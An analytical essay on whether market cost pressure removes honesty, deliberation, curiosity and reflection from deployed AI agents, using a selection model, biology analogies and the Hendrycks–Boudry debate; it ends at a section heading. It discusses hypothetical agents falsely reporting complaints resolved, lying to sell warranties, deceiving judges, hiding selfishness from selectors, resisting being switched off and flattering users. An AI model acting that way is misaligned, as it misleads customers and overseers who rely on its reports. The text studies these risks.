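# Does cost pressure on deployed AI agents remove dispositions that do not serve the task?

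## The question and the argument behind it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a database, a web browser or a command line. It consists of a language model, which reads and produces text, instructions for the model, and software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. A shop's customer-support agent, for instance, reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks the refund rules, issues the refund and writes a reply. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. An operator (here the shop, or a firm it hires) builds the agent using the model and pays for each run.

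Operators therefore gain whenever they can get the same measured result with less computing, less time or less lost revenue. That incentive is cost pressure. An agent that double-checks its work, or tells a customer something that loses a sale, costs its operator more than one that doesn't. If operators keep picking the cheaper agent and nothing they measure captures the difference, such habits could become rare among deployed agents without anyone deciding to remove them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) calls the question of how competition shapes the agents that firms train and deploy important, and says economists have the tools to answer it.

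Most agents deployed in 2025 were fairly modest. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. About 70% relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model instead of retraining one, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and over 90% served people, mostly a company's own employees, rather than other software. Newer agents can run far longer. On the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model released in November 2026, Anthropic reports engineering runs that last for days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds of others.

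### What a run costs

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Each model has one price for input tokens, which it reads, and a higher price for output tokens, which it produces. Prices also vary widely between models. OpenAI's late 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. In Anthropic's *Pricing*, output from the small Claude Haiku 5.5 starts at 50 cents per million tokens, an eightieth of the price of output from Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic advises operators to reserve the small model for simple tasks.

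Current models usually produce reasoning tokens, text in which they work through the problem, before they answer or act. OpenAI hides this text from the operator but bills it as output, and a single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The operator can adjust the amount with an effort setting that ranges, depending on the model, from "none" to "max". OpenAI suggests "low" for customer support. It recommends "xhigh", the level just below "max", only when an operator's own tests show a clear benefit that justifies the extra delay and cost.

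The amount an agent reads grows faster than the number of steps it takes, because the model keeps no memory between steps and the software re-sends the instructions, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far each time. If each step adds *a* tokens to the history, an agent that takes *n* steps re-reads *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of its own past. With 2,000 tokens a step, that is 90,000 tokens over ten steps and 380,000 over twenty, about four times as many. Users can also pay for the same reasoning more than once, since some of OpenAI's models carry it forward into later steps by default. Model developers give a steep discount on text the model has recently read, but input still makes up most of the cost. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models repair real software faults and found that the work took about 1,200 times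 as many tokens as a chat about code, with input as the main cost even after the discount. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites usage data in which input made up about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session.

A single run is still inexpensive. Anthropic's sample bill for an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5, using 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, is 58 cents. Teams that use agents to support doctors or senior engineers told Pan and colleagues that running costs were negligible compared with those professionals' pay. Running costs matter more for an agent that does a small job a very large number of times.

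A support agent that thinks for 8,000 tokens on each complaint, at $10 per million tokens (the output price of GPT-6.2 Sol), costs 8 cents per complaint in thinking alone. A second version that thinks for 3,000 tokens costs 3 cents. Over a million complaints, that comes to $80,000 for the first version and $30,000 for the second. If both resolve the same share of complaints, switching to the second saves the operator $50,000 with no visible difference in the results.

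The missing 5,000 tokens quite possibly did nothing useful. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same problem four times, success peaked at an intermediate cost and then levelled off, and the most expensive runs contained a lot of repeated viewing and editing of the same files. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning itself. In one solution they analysed, the word "Wait" near the start began a check that uncovered a misreading of the problem. Over a thousand tokens later, another "Wait" reopened a step the model had already confirmed and wasted 700 tokens. They use the model's confidence in each token to separate "core" tokens from "redundant" ones, which include exploratory text. They judge the value of cutting the redundant tokens by whether the final answers stay correct.

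That seems a reasonable test for a mathematics problem, but it could miss something in a support agent's work. Suppose the agent used 300 of the 5,000 tokens to notice that a sentence in its draft reply was technically true but would mislead the customer, and to rewrite it. The complaint counts as resolved either way, so the operator's figures show no difference between those 300 tokens and the ones that only repeated earlier reasoning.

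### Four dispositions

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines an AI system's character as the dispositions that shape how it handles ethically significant choices. It attributes character to the whole system, including the operator's instructions and any output filters, and not only to the trained model. An operator under cost pressure can therefore change an agent's dispositions without changing the model, by rewriting its instructions or lowering its effort setting.

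The worry is particularly about honesty, deliberation, curiosity and reflection. Honesty means telling the truth even when it is inconvenient. For example, a customer about to buy an extended warranty asks whether it covers water damage, the agent says it doesn't, and the shop loses the sale. Deliberation means weighing the alternatives before acting. Before refunding one of two identical charges on an account, an agent might consider whether the customer bought two of the same item.

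Curiosity leads an agent to look into things its task does not require. For example, the support agent notices that several complaints this week mention the same batch of kettles and looks up the batch, though it could have closed those tickets without checking. An agent reflects when it examines its own conclusions, methods and aims. After forty complaints in one day, the support agent reconsiders its reading of the refund rule, finds it too strict, and reports which customers it wrongly turned away.

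Deliberation, curiosity and reflection cost mainly tokens and time. Honesty costs mainly revenue, though checking whether a statement is true takes tokens as well.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting these dispositions to disappear runs as follows.

1. Agents differ in dispositions that cost computing or sales.
2. Some of these dispositions add nothing to what the buyer measures.
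3. Builders and buyers choose agents by measured result per dollar.
4. They copy the versions they choose and drop the others.
5. Nothing restores the lost dispositions as fast as they go.

Conclusion: those dispositions become rare among deployed agents.

The differences in premise 1 have to be stable features of the agents, since a choice between agents can only act on what reliably distinguishes them. Differences in token use are stable. Bai and colleagues compared eight models on 230 problems that all of them solved and 100 that all of them failed, and the models ranked similarly for token use on both sets. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how each model behaves rather than to the difficulty of the work. They counted habits such as repeatedly opening the same files but did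 not measure honesty or curiosity, so applying the premise to those dispositions goes beyond their evidence.

Premise 2 depends on what buyers measure. Of the builders Pan and colleagues surveyed, 80% wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to save human working hours, but only 12% named reducing risk. One practical reason they give is that a team can time a task with and without the agent, whereas a reduction in risk takes a long time to show. The premise is limited to "some" dispositions because buyers do notice and pay for others. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 flags results that don't reproduce and is more willing than earlier models to question conclusions it has inherited, which helps it find the root causes of software faults. The premise covers only the cases where such behaviour does not show up in the buyer's figures, as when the agent looked up the kettle batch after it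 could already have closed the ticket.

Many anecdotes support the claim that people choose by result per dollar. In the spring of 2026 some technology executives treated heavy token use as a mark of a good employee, but by July the bills had arrived. In ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), a Bain & Company consultant described clients whose token costs were doubling almost every other month, and gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month. Many firms turned to routing software, which sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. AT&T used it to cut the cost of coding and some other AI tasks by as much as 56%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). Sellers also compete on result per dollar. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra as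 delivering "more useful work per dollar" and trained it to finish tasks in fewer tokens. Researchers have also developed training methods that penalise long reasoning directly.

A banking experiment illustrates how premises 2 and 3 work together. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, adapted an agent's instructions to each of several models and compared task success with running cost at three budget levels. One configuration also passed difficult situations to a larger model. This procedure needs a test of success. Suppose the test is whether the right transfer went through. A set-up that also warns customers about a fee then scores no higher than one that does not, and it scores lower per dollar if the warning takes extra tokens.

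Copying turns these separate purchases into selection, in which variants that do better on some criterion are copied more and the others are dropped. With software this can happen very quickly. An operator who finds that the 3,000-token agent does as well as the longer-thinking 8,000-token one can put it on every incoming complaint the same afternoon. Developers copy on a larger scale, because many operators build on the same few models, and a change in one model's habits reaches all of its operators at the next upgrade. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) simulates this process on a small scale. Agents earn money by doing arithmetic, new agents replace the bankrupt ones, and the population develops undesirable traits that the market never directly rewarded.

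The conclusion would not follow without premise 5. A developer can restore a lost disposition by training it back in, for example with each new model. A law, a professional standard or a buyer who starts to measure honesty could also restore it. If operators remove some deliberation every month and each new release restores all of it, deliberation stays common however strong the market pressure against it. The argument therefore needs to claim that operators and developers remove these dispositions, on balance, faster than anyone restores them.

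The argument doesn't require anyone to dislike honesty or want thoughtless agents. Everyone involved can regret the result and still save the $50,000. The argument concludes only that the dispositions become rare, though a long-run version holds that sustained competition eventually removes whatever has no use. MacAskill and Davidson treat a similar argument as the main objection to their own view, which is that developers should take great care over the characters they give their models. The objection is that competition for profit, users and power will override those choices.

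The answer matters for safety because people may come to depend on these dispositions in rare situations that no buyer tests for. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, a logistics agent comes across a pattern of orders that points to a bioweapon but does nothing, because its developer trained it just to do its job. The answer also matters for the long-term future because MacAskill and Davidson expect AI systems to take part in almost all of the world's most important decisions. The dispositions still common when that happens would influence how honestly AI systems advise people and how readily they help people reconsider their goals.

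## Costly, idle and useful dispositions: a simple model of selection

How rare a disposition becomes depends on how it affects an agent's measured result per dollar. If an agent with the disposition delivers less measured result per dollar than an otherwise identical agent without it, the disposition is costly and selection works against it. If the agent delivers more, the disposition is useful and selection favours it. If both agents deliver the same, the disposition is idle, and selection neither removes nor maintains it.

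A disposition can be useful in one job and costly in another. Checking every answer twice is worth the expense in an agent that prepares tax returns, as long as the operator counts errors. In an agent that suggests names for pets, the same checking adds expense with no benefit.

Operators can also misjudge which kind of disposition they have, because small differences in results are hard to detect. Suppose an operator tries two versions of a support agent on 1,000 complaints each, and both would resolve 80% of complaints in the long run. In about a quarter of such trials, chance alone will put them two or more percentage points apart. A difference in token use is much easier to detect. So an operator could easily reject a habit that adds 5% to the cost of an 8-cent run and resolves an extra half a percentage point of complaints, even if it saves money overall. If each unresolved complaint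 takes up $5 of an employee's time, the habit costs 0.4 cents per complaint and saves 2.5 cents.

### What "serving the task" can mean

"Serves the task" could mean that a disposition raises the score the buyer measures, that it serves the operator's real interest, or that it serves everyone the work affects. Selection acts on the score, so the interests of the operator and everyone else influence which dispositions survive only to the extent that the score reflects them.

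Suppose the shop scores its support agent by complaints closed per dollar. Closing a ticket before the customer has had time to reply raises the score but hurts the shop, because some of those customers will buy elsewhere next time. Talking customers out of refunds they are legally owed could raise both the score and the shop's profits for years, at the customers' expense. Looking up the suspicious batch of kettles lowers the score slightly, but it helps both the shop and its customers if the kettles turn out to be dangerous.

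Cost pressure can therefore remove a habit that the operator would pay to keep if it knew what the habit did. The operator has a reason to correct this, and may change its measure once it notices that customers aren't coming back. It has much less reason to count harm to other people unless a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes it pay for that harm.

Computing costs also differ from the cost of lost sales. The 300 tokens that an agent spends on correcting a misleading sentence cost 0.3 cents at $10 per million. If the shop makes $20 on an extended warranty, one honest answer that loses the sale costs as much as about 6,700 of those corrections. If token prices halved, the operator would save half as much by cutting deliberation and would have less reason to cut it, but the honest answer would still cost $20. However, the lost sale affects selection only if someone records it. In a shop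 that scores its agent purely on closed complaints, honesty about the warranty is idle, apart from any tokens it uses.

### The copying model

The model has a large population of agents, some with a costly disposition and some without. In each round, operators copy the agents that have it at 1 − *s* times the rate of those that lack it, where *s* is the strength of selection. At *s* = 0.05, operators make 95 copies of an agent with the disposition for every 100 they make of an agent without it.

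If a share *p* of the agents has the disposition, the odds of having it are *p*/(1 − *p*). Each round multiplies those odds by 1 − *s*, so after *t* rounds they equal the starting odds times (1 − *s*)ᵗ. For the share to fall from 90% to 10%, the odds must fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. That takes about 86 rounds at *s* = 0.05 and about 20 at *s* = 0.2.

A round is one cycle of comparing and copying, and its length in calendar time could vary a lot. If operators compare agents every month, 86 rounds last about seven years. If they compare every week, the same 86 rounds take 20 months. Nor is *s* simply the difference in price. One agent may cost 8 cents per complaint and another 3 cents, but if no operator ever compares them, *s* is zero. (Whether real AI markets select strongly enough for the model to matter is a separate question.)

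Biologists use the same model for organisms that carry one copy of each gene. In the University of British Columbia's lecture slides on selection, the change in a variant's share each round depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the variant's current share. Selection is therefore slow when nearly every agent has the disposition, because there are few cheaper agents to copy. At *s* = 0.05, a disposition loses less than half a percentage point in a round when 90% of agents have it, and about 1.3 points when 50% do.

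For an idle disposition, *s* is zero, so copying does not change its share. It can still disappear through by-product loss, when a developer or operator changes the agent for some other purpose and the change also removes the disposition. If 2% of copies lose it each round, half of the agents that started with it will have lost it after about 35 rounds.

Each disposition in the table starts out in 90% of agents. In the third column, developers also restore the costly disposition each round to 1% of the agents that lack it.

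| Rounds | Costly (*s* = 0.05) | Costly (*s* = 0.05), 1% restored | Idle, 2% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| 50 | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| 100 | 5% | 28% | 12% |
| 200 | 0.03% | 20% | 1.6% |

For about the first 50 rounds, the idle disposition does worse than the costly one. A small leak that affects every agent can do more damage early on than selection does, so a disposition can be lost even when nobody has a reason to remove it.

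### Restoration decides between rarity and extinction

In the third column, the share stops falling at 20%. Copying multiplies the share of agents without the disposition by 1/(1 − *sp*) each round, since those agents do better than average. If developers then restore the disposition to a fraction *u* of the agents that lack it, they multiply that share by 1 − *u*. The two effects cancel when *sp* = *u*, so the disposition's share settles at *u*/*s*. With *u* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.05, that is 20%. Doubling *s* would halve it to 10%. If *u* is larger than *s*, the disposition spreads to every agent, even though selection acts against it.

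The share of agents with an idle disposition settles near *u*/(*u* + *v*), where *u* is the fraction of agents lacking it that developers restore it to each round, and *v* is the fraction of agents having it that lose it. If developers restore it to 1% and 2% lose it as a by-product of other changes, about a third of agents end up with it. To keep it in the majority, developers have to restore it at a higher rate than it is lost.

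Restoration may well come in bursts, when new models are released. Suppose a developer brings a costly disposition back to 90% of agents every ten rounds. Before each release, the share falls to 84% at *s* = 0.05 and to 49% at *s* = 0.2. This assumes that operators adopt the new model and don't immediately switch the disposition off in their instructions.

The model suggests that premise 5, that nothing restores the lost dispositions as fast as they go, matters more than the exact strength of selection. Without restoration, any costly disposition declines towards zero, and a smaller *s* only slows the decline. Under steady restoration, the disposition may become rare but doesn't die out. In a population of 10,000 agents, the 0.03% in the second column is about three agents, whereas 20% is 2,000, enough for a buyer who started to measure honesty to find and copy.

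### Two cases from biology

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) selected RNA only for how fast it was copied. They put RNA from a virus that infects bacteria into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the necessary building blocks. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers, cutting the time between them in stages to five minutes to favour the molecules that finished copying first. After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th it had lost 83% of its length and was multiplying 15 times as fast as the original.

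The virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the test tube it needed no coat, and the experimenters supplied the enzyme. Those genes were costly rather than idle, because a longer molecule takes longer to copy. The sequences that the enzyme uses to recognise the RNA were useful, because a molecule that lost them would have left no copies.

The experiment has become a popular image of what competition might do to minds. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* compares it to a future in which people shed whatever they no longer need for competing, and describes RNA that shrank from 4,500 units to 220. The 1967 molecule shrank less, from 3,600 units to 550, according to Levisohn and Spiegelman's *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (1969).

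That later paper also gives a less bleak picture, because different conditions produced different molecules. When Levisohn and Spiegelman made one of the building blocks scarce, they obtained a variant that multiplied 56% faster under scarcity than an earlier fast-copying variant of about the same length. When they added a chemical that interferes with copying, they obtained RNA that resisted it. What the molecules kept or gained depended on the conditions the experimenters set, much as an agent's dispositions would depend on what buyers measure.

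The outcome also depended on what the molecules were supplied with. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, the RNA had to carry the gene for its own copying enzyme. Shortened RNAs without the gene still appeared and were copied by the enzyme that the others made. But when the researchers divided the mixture into tiny droplets, the full-length RNA could keep multiplying alongside the shortened ones.

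The Mexican cavefish is a harder case, because biologists disagree about why it lost its eyes. Its relatives in surface rivers can see. One explanation is that eyes use a lot of energy, so a blind fish would have an advantage when food is scarce. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* puts the energy used for vision at 15% of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish. The rival explanation, which goes back to Darwin's suggestion of "disuse", is that a fish with a defective eye gene is no worse off in the dark than its neighbours, so defects can build up even if eyes use no energy.

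There is some evidence for both disuse and selection against eyes. In *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) cite the many mutations in the fish's eye genes in support of disuse, and genetic analyses that point to selection. The eyes may also have disappeared as a side effect. Greater activity of the gene *sonic hedgehog* gives the fish more taste buds and larger jaws, which may help it feed in the dark, but also makes its eyes degenerate. If an AI agent lost a disposition in this way, it would count as by-product loss.

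Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, conclude that selection and neutral mutation most likely both contributed. They complain that in most studies, researchers look for one process and, once they find it, don't try to rule out the other. Similarly, if AI agents became less curious, that alone wouldn't show that cost pressure had selected against curiosity.

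Cavefish also have something like restoration, because sighted fish from the surface keep entering the caves. Cartwright and colleagues modelled this immigration together with mutation and selection. They estimated that blindness would need a selective advantage of at least 0.005, and perhaps as much as 0.5, to take over. Without any advantage, it could take over only if immigration was rarer than the mutations that cause blindness, which matches the rule for idle dispositions above. Culver and colleagues report that selection overcomes immigration in this model only when the advantage is more than 48 times the immigration rate. In the copying model for agents, the share starts to fall once *s* is slightly larger than *u*. The conditions differ partly because fish carry two copies of each gene, so a recessive variant for blindness has little effect while it is rare, and agents have no obvious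 equivalent.

The analogies also leave out intent. Developers can restore a disposition on purpose, whereas surface fish that enter caves restore eyesight without intending to. Extinction is less final in software too, because a developer can bring back an archived model, as Mills and colleagues could with the samples they froze during their experiment.

Chance may matter more for AI, however. The copying model here ignores random changes in the shares, as LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection* does at first, which is reasonable for a very large population. But because so many agents run on a few models, a single training decision could remove a disposition from a large fraction of them at once, or restore it.

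### Hard cases

An agent's disposition to admit failure can be costly, idle or useful. Suppose a shop's support agent can't solve one complaint in ten. If the shop relies on the agent's own reports, an agent that admits its failures scores 90% and one that marks everything as resolved scores 100%, so admitting failure is costly. If the shop instead counts a complaint as resolved when the customer hasn't written again within a month, both agents score about 90% and the admission is idle. It becomes useful if an employee takes over the complaints the agent gives up on and solves them in time to count.

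A coding agent that reports a flaw outside its assignment is harder to classify. Say a company asks it to correct how a web page displays dates, and in the same file it sees that the login page allows unlimited password guesses. A 200-token warning costs 0.2 cents at $10 per million tokens and does not help the agent pass the test that checks the dates. Strictly speaking, the disposition is costly, but few operators would select against so small a cost. Searching for such flaws in files the agent had no need to open, however, might double the bill. So it helps to treat reporting flaws the agent happens to see and searching for more as separate dispositions. Both serve the company's real interest and the people whose accounts are at risk, but cost pressure acts much more strongly against searching.

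Some dispositions matter only in very rare situations, like the bioweapon orders in MacAskill and Davidson's scenario. Suppose such a situation comes up once in a million runs. An operator that tests an agent on 1,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If the right response would save the operator $10,000, the disposition is worth an average of one cent per run, the price of 1,000 output tokens at $10 per million, but tests comparing agents will almost never show this benefit. If the harm falls on other people, the response may save the operator nothing. Selection can't maintain a disposition whose benefits almost never appear in tests, but it also puts little pressure on the disposition if it costs nothing in the other 999,999 runs.

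*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) reviews animal behaviours that have outlived their use. Some Californian ground squirrels have lived without snakes for between 70,000 and 300,000 years and still defend themselves when they meet one, although their resistance to venom has declined. One explanation Rayner and colleagues offer is that a behaviour which appears only in a particular situation places little burden on the animal the rest of the time, whereas an animal has to build and maintain its bodily defences whether it needs them or not.

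But even an unused trait can take energy to keep. Some bacteria survive harsh conditions by turning into spores. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, estimate that forming and reviving a spore takes about 10% of a cell's energy budget. A growing cell doesn't use the genes for this, but it still has to copy them each time it divides. By their calculation, deleting a stretch about as long as a typical gene saves enough energy for selection to favour the deletion. Bacteria lose the trait much faster when they make spores they don't need. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, kept renewing the bacteria's food and found that spore production had fallen by the fourth of 11 transfers.

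The cost of an idle disposition in an AI agent depends on where it is stored. A disposition trained into the model adds nothing to the bill until something triggers it. If it is a 200-token paragraph in the operator's instructions, the agent processes that paragraph again at every step. Over ten steps, at $2 per million input tokens, this costs 0.4 cents per run before any discount for repeated text, or $4,000 over a million runs. An operator trimming the instructions to save money could easily delete the paragraph because they have never seen it affect what the agent does.

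Training the disposition into the model avoids that expense but doesn't protect the disposition from by-product loss. Developers also alter their models far faster than evolution alters squirrels. Suppose that each round, 2% of the agents that still have the disposition lose it, and all the agents together complete 10,000 runs. After 35 rounds and 350,000 runs, about half the agents have lost the disposition, and there is a 70% chance that the situation it was meant for has never come up.

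## Whether AI markets select strongly enough

In the copying model, a costly disposition declines only if operators compare agents on cost and copy the cheaper ones. According to premises 3 and 4, they do. The best-known argument that AI development works this way is Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, feared something larger than lost deliberation, namely that the most influential AI agents would turn out selfish and that humans would lose control to them. He first argues that selection acts on AI at all, and then considers what it would favour.

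### Three conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which natural selection occurs: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so Hendrycks applies them to products too. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft later built its Edge browser on the technology underneath Chrome, so the design spread to a rival company even though browsers don't have offspring.

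Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet all three conditions. They vary because companies, armies and private users want agents adapted to their own purposes. New agents resemble old ones because developers modify what they already have, and even when training a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training exercises that worked before. Some agents spread faster than others because people adopt the ones that are accurate, cheap or hard to do without. Change could be very quick because it depends on the number of generations, and software can go through many in a day.

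He then argues that selection will favour selfish agents, meaning agents that behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it does better whenever undetected lawbreaking is profitable. Deception could spread in a similar way, because people who train a model reward the answers they believe to be true, and an agent that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is. Agents that a business can't easily switch off will also last longer.

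Animals often help relatives and others who may return the favour. Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would make AIs kind to humans. He expects them to make AIs cooperate with one another and leave people out, because AIs are more closely related to one another than to us, and humans would have little to offer far more capable agents.

The lawbreaking example resembles the one about the shop whose agent could sell more warranties by lying. But it leaves out how other people react, which makes it less decisive than it looks. A company known to use agents that lie when they can get away with it may face more checks, more lawsuits and warier customers, so the option to lie can cost the company money even if the agent never uses it.

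Hendrycks supports the first part of his argument with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that suits agents copied in rounds:

change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average change in *z* between original and copy

Here *z* is the trait, *f* is the rate at which people copy an agent, and *f̄* is its average. The first term is positive if agents with more of the trait are copied more. If a share *p* of agents has a costly disposition and selection against it has strength *s*, this term equals −*sp*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *sp*), which matches the decline in the copying model. By-product loss and restoration both belong in the second term.

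The equation holds for any population, so it doesn't determine how large either term is for AI. Hendrycks accepts that the risk is a matter of degree. He writes that anyone who thinks selection will be weak has to argue that agents will adapt slowly, that there will be few different agents and that there will be little competition. But not all three are needed. If every agent ran on the same model with the same instructions, the first term would be zero however hard the companies competed.

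### Breeding and evolution in the wild

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They first argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He compares evolving populations on features such as how accurately individuals are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. In the standard biological case, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them slightly. AI developers borrow from rivals and older products, often replace a system wholesale, and have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

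Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people decide which AI systems survive. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and they kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. These dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, as Lewontin's conditions require, yet they have become less selfish towards humans. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of his terms halfway through. He shows that AI undergoes natural selection in a minimal sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody chooses which systems survive.

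Hendrycks had anticipated the objection, arguing that people nominally in charge choose what keeps them competitive rather than what they would ideally want, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection matters little. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition did not erode safety in aviation or nuclear power. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Under strict regulation, nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although early critics had expected companies to cut corners in the rush to build cheap reactors.

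They also consider an agent that understands how people select it and hides its selfishness. They reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so selection hasn't explained where the selfishness came from. Selection would explain it only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and reacting. They do accept that evolution could well produce the agents Hendrycks fears if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

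This is a good reply to the claim that markets will breed selfish, power-hungry agents. It gives much less reason to expect the dispositions in question here to survive, because the five premises require only that breeders choose by measured result per dollar, not that agents be selfish or wild. The paper quotes Darwin: "man can act only on external and visible characters". A dog's temper is visible to anyone who lives with it, but the few hundred tokens in which a support agent corrects a misleading sentence do not show up in the shop's figures. Breeders who could not see how they were changing a plant's genes sometimes produced poisonous crops, as often happened with potatoes.

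The comparison with airlines has the same limit. A crash is public, investigators look for the cause, and passengers can book with another airline. But a customer who wrongly believes that a warranty covers water damage may never find out. If they do, they may not know whether the agent, the shop or their own memory was at fault.

### Self-improving agents

The debate resumed in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI could soon begin to evolve by itself. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. They think some current techniques are edging towards ecosystem scenarios. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has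 a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. These changes can also improve the agents' ability to rewrite themselves.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), replies that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a form of breeding, because humans chose the two tests that largely determine which agents produce successors. The tests are SWE-bench, a set of software faults to repair, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. Boudry seems right, but the system also fits premises 3 and 4 very closely, because copying follows a score almost automatically. An agent that honestly reports doubts about its own repair gains nothing on either test, so nothing in the process would keep that habit.

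Müller and his co-authors also object that no one is in charge of breeding AI. Anyone can copy and change a model whose developer has published it, and users, hobbyists and competitors all select for different things. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced a great variety of crops and dogs without a central plan. He argues that when people select for different things, AI is less likely to converge on one selfish type.

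That argument works for preferences that differ. A bank, a games studio and a shop may want very different manners from their agents, but all three pay for tokens, so they could all cut the same deliberation to save money. Central control would not prevent this either. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Müller and his co-authors want human control over the "reproduction" of AI systems to be absolute and complete, but humans with that control could still choose the cheapest agent every time.

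Boudry has stronger evidence for restoration. He writes that when a model appears to deceive people, its developer retrains it and selects against the behaviour in later releases. Premise 5 fails for dispositions that developers watch in this way, though it is more plausible for those that nobody tests.

### What buyers reward

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks for reaching extreme conclusions without a formal model, when biology and economics have many. He wanted the model to assume that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first. He also wanted it to assume that people can use contracts to reward AIs for good work, as they do with employees, and can stop investing in AIs that shirk.

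Harris has since built a model that makes something like the first assumption. In it, AI programs design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing each program gets, which determines how many successors it has. The population's average success need not rise, because programs may design successors that are worse than themselves. But it does rise to the highest level the programs can reach if success has an upper limit and every program has some fixed chance of producing an exact, "locked" copy of itself.

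A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose one program and all its descendants grow by 5% a generation, while another does not grow in the first generation but designs successors that grow by 10%. The second line is ahead by the third generation. If deliberation made an AI worse at answering complaints but better at designing its successors, selection on long-run results could favour deliberation. This applies only where AIs design their successors and people consider the successors' results when choosing an AI. Neither condition holds when a shop picks a support agent to handle this month's complaints.

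Harris also shows what can go wrong when people's choices don't match their interests. If usefulness and deception both lead humans to give a program more computing power, evolution selects for both. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective results, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement. This removes the reward for fooling a judge but doesn't reward candour. For example, if an agent is scored on a computer's count of closed complaints, telling customers the truth about a warranty adds nothing to its score.

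Cowen returned to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026). He writes that some women may prefer "cads", men who sleep around, even though these men are bad for them. The preference can survive because the women's sons may also sleep around and leave many children. He sees nothing comparable in the market for AI. He will buy a company's next model only if the last one pleased him, so AI models evolve towards usefulness and sycophancy, or flattering the user. He considers these pressures fairly benign. His main exception is military buyers, who value obedience very highly and may give bad orders.

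Consumers are a better safeguard than mates when the person who chooses the agent also bears the consequences and can see them. A programmer whose agent falsely says a test passed will often find out within minutes and may switch to another agent. When a shop chooses a support agent, however, its customers bear the consequences. Cowen's own example of sycophancy also shows how an agent can please the person who chooses it by being less truthful. Contracts have a similar weakness, since a buyer can reward only work that somebody checks.

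### Prompts, products, models and companies

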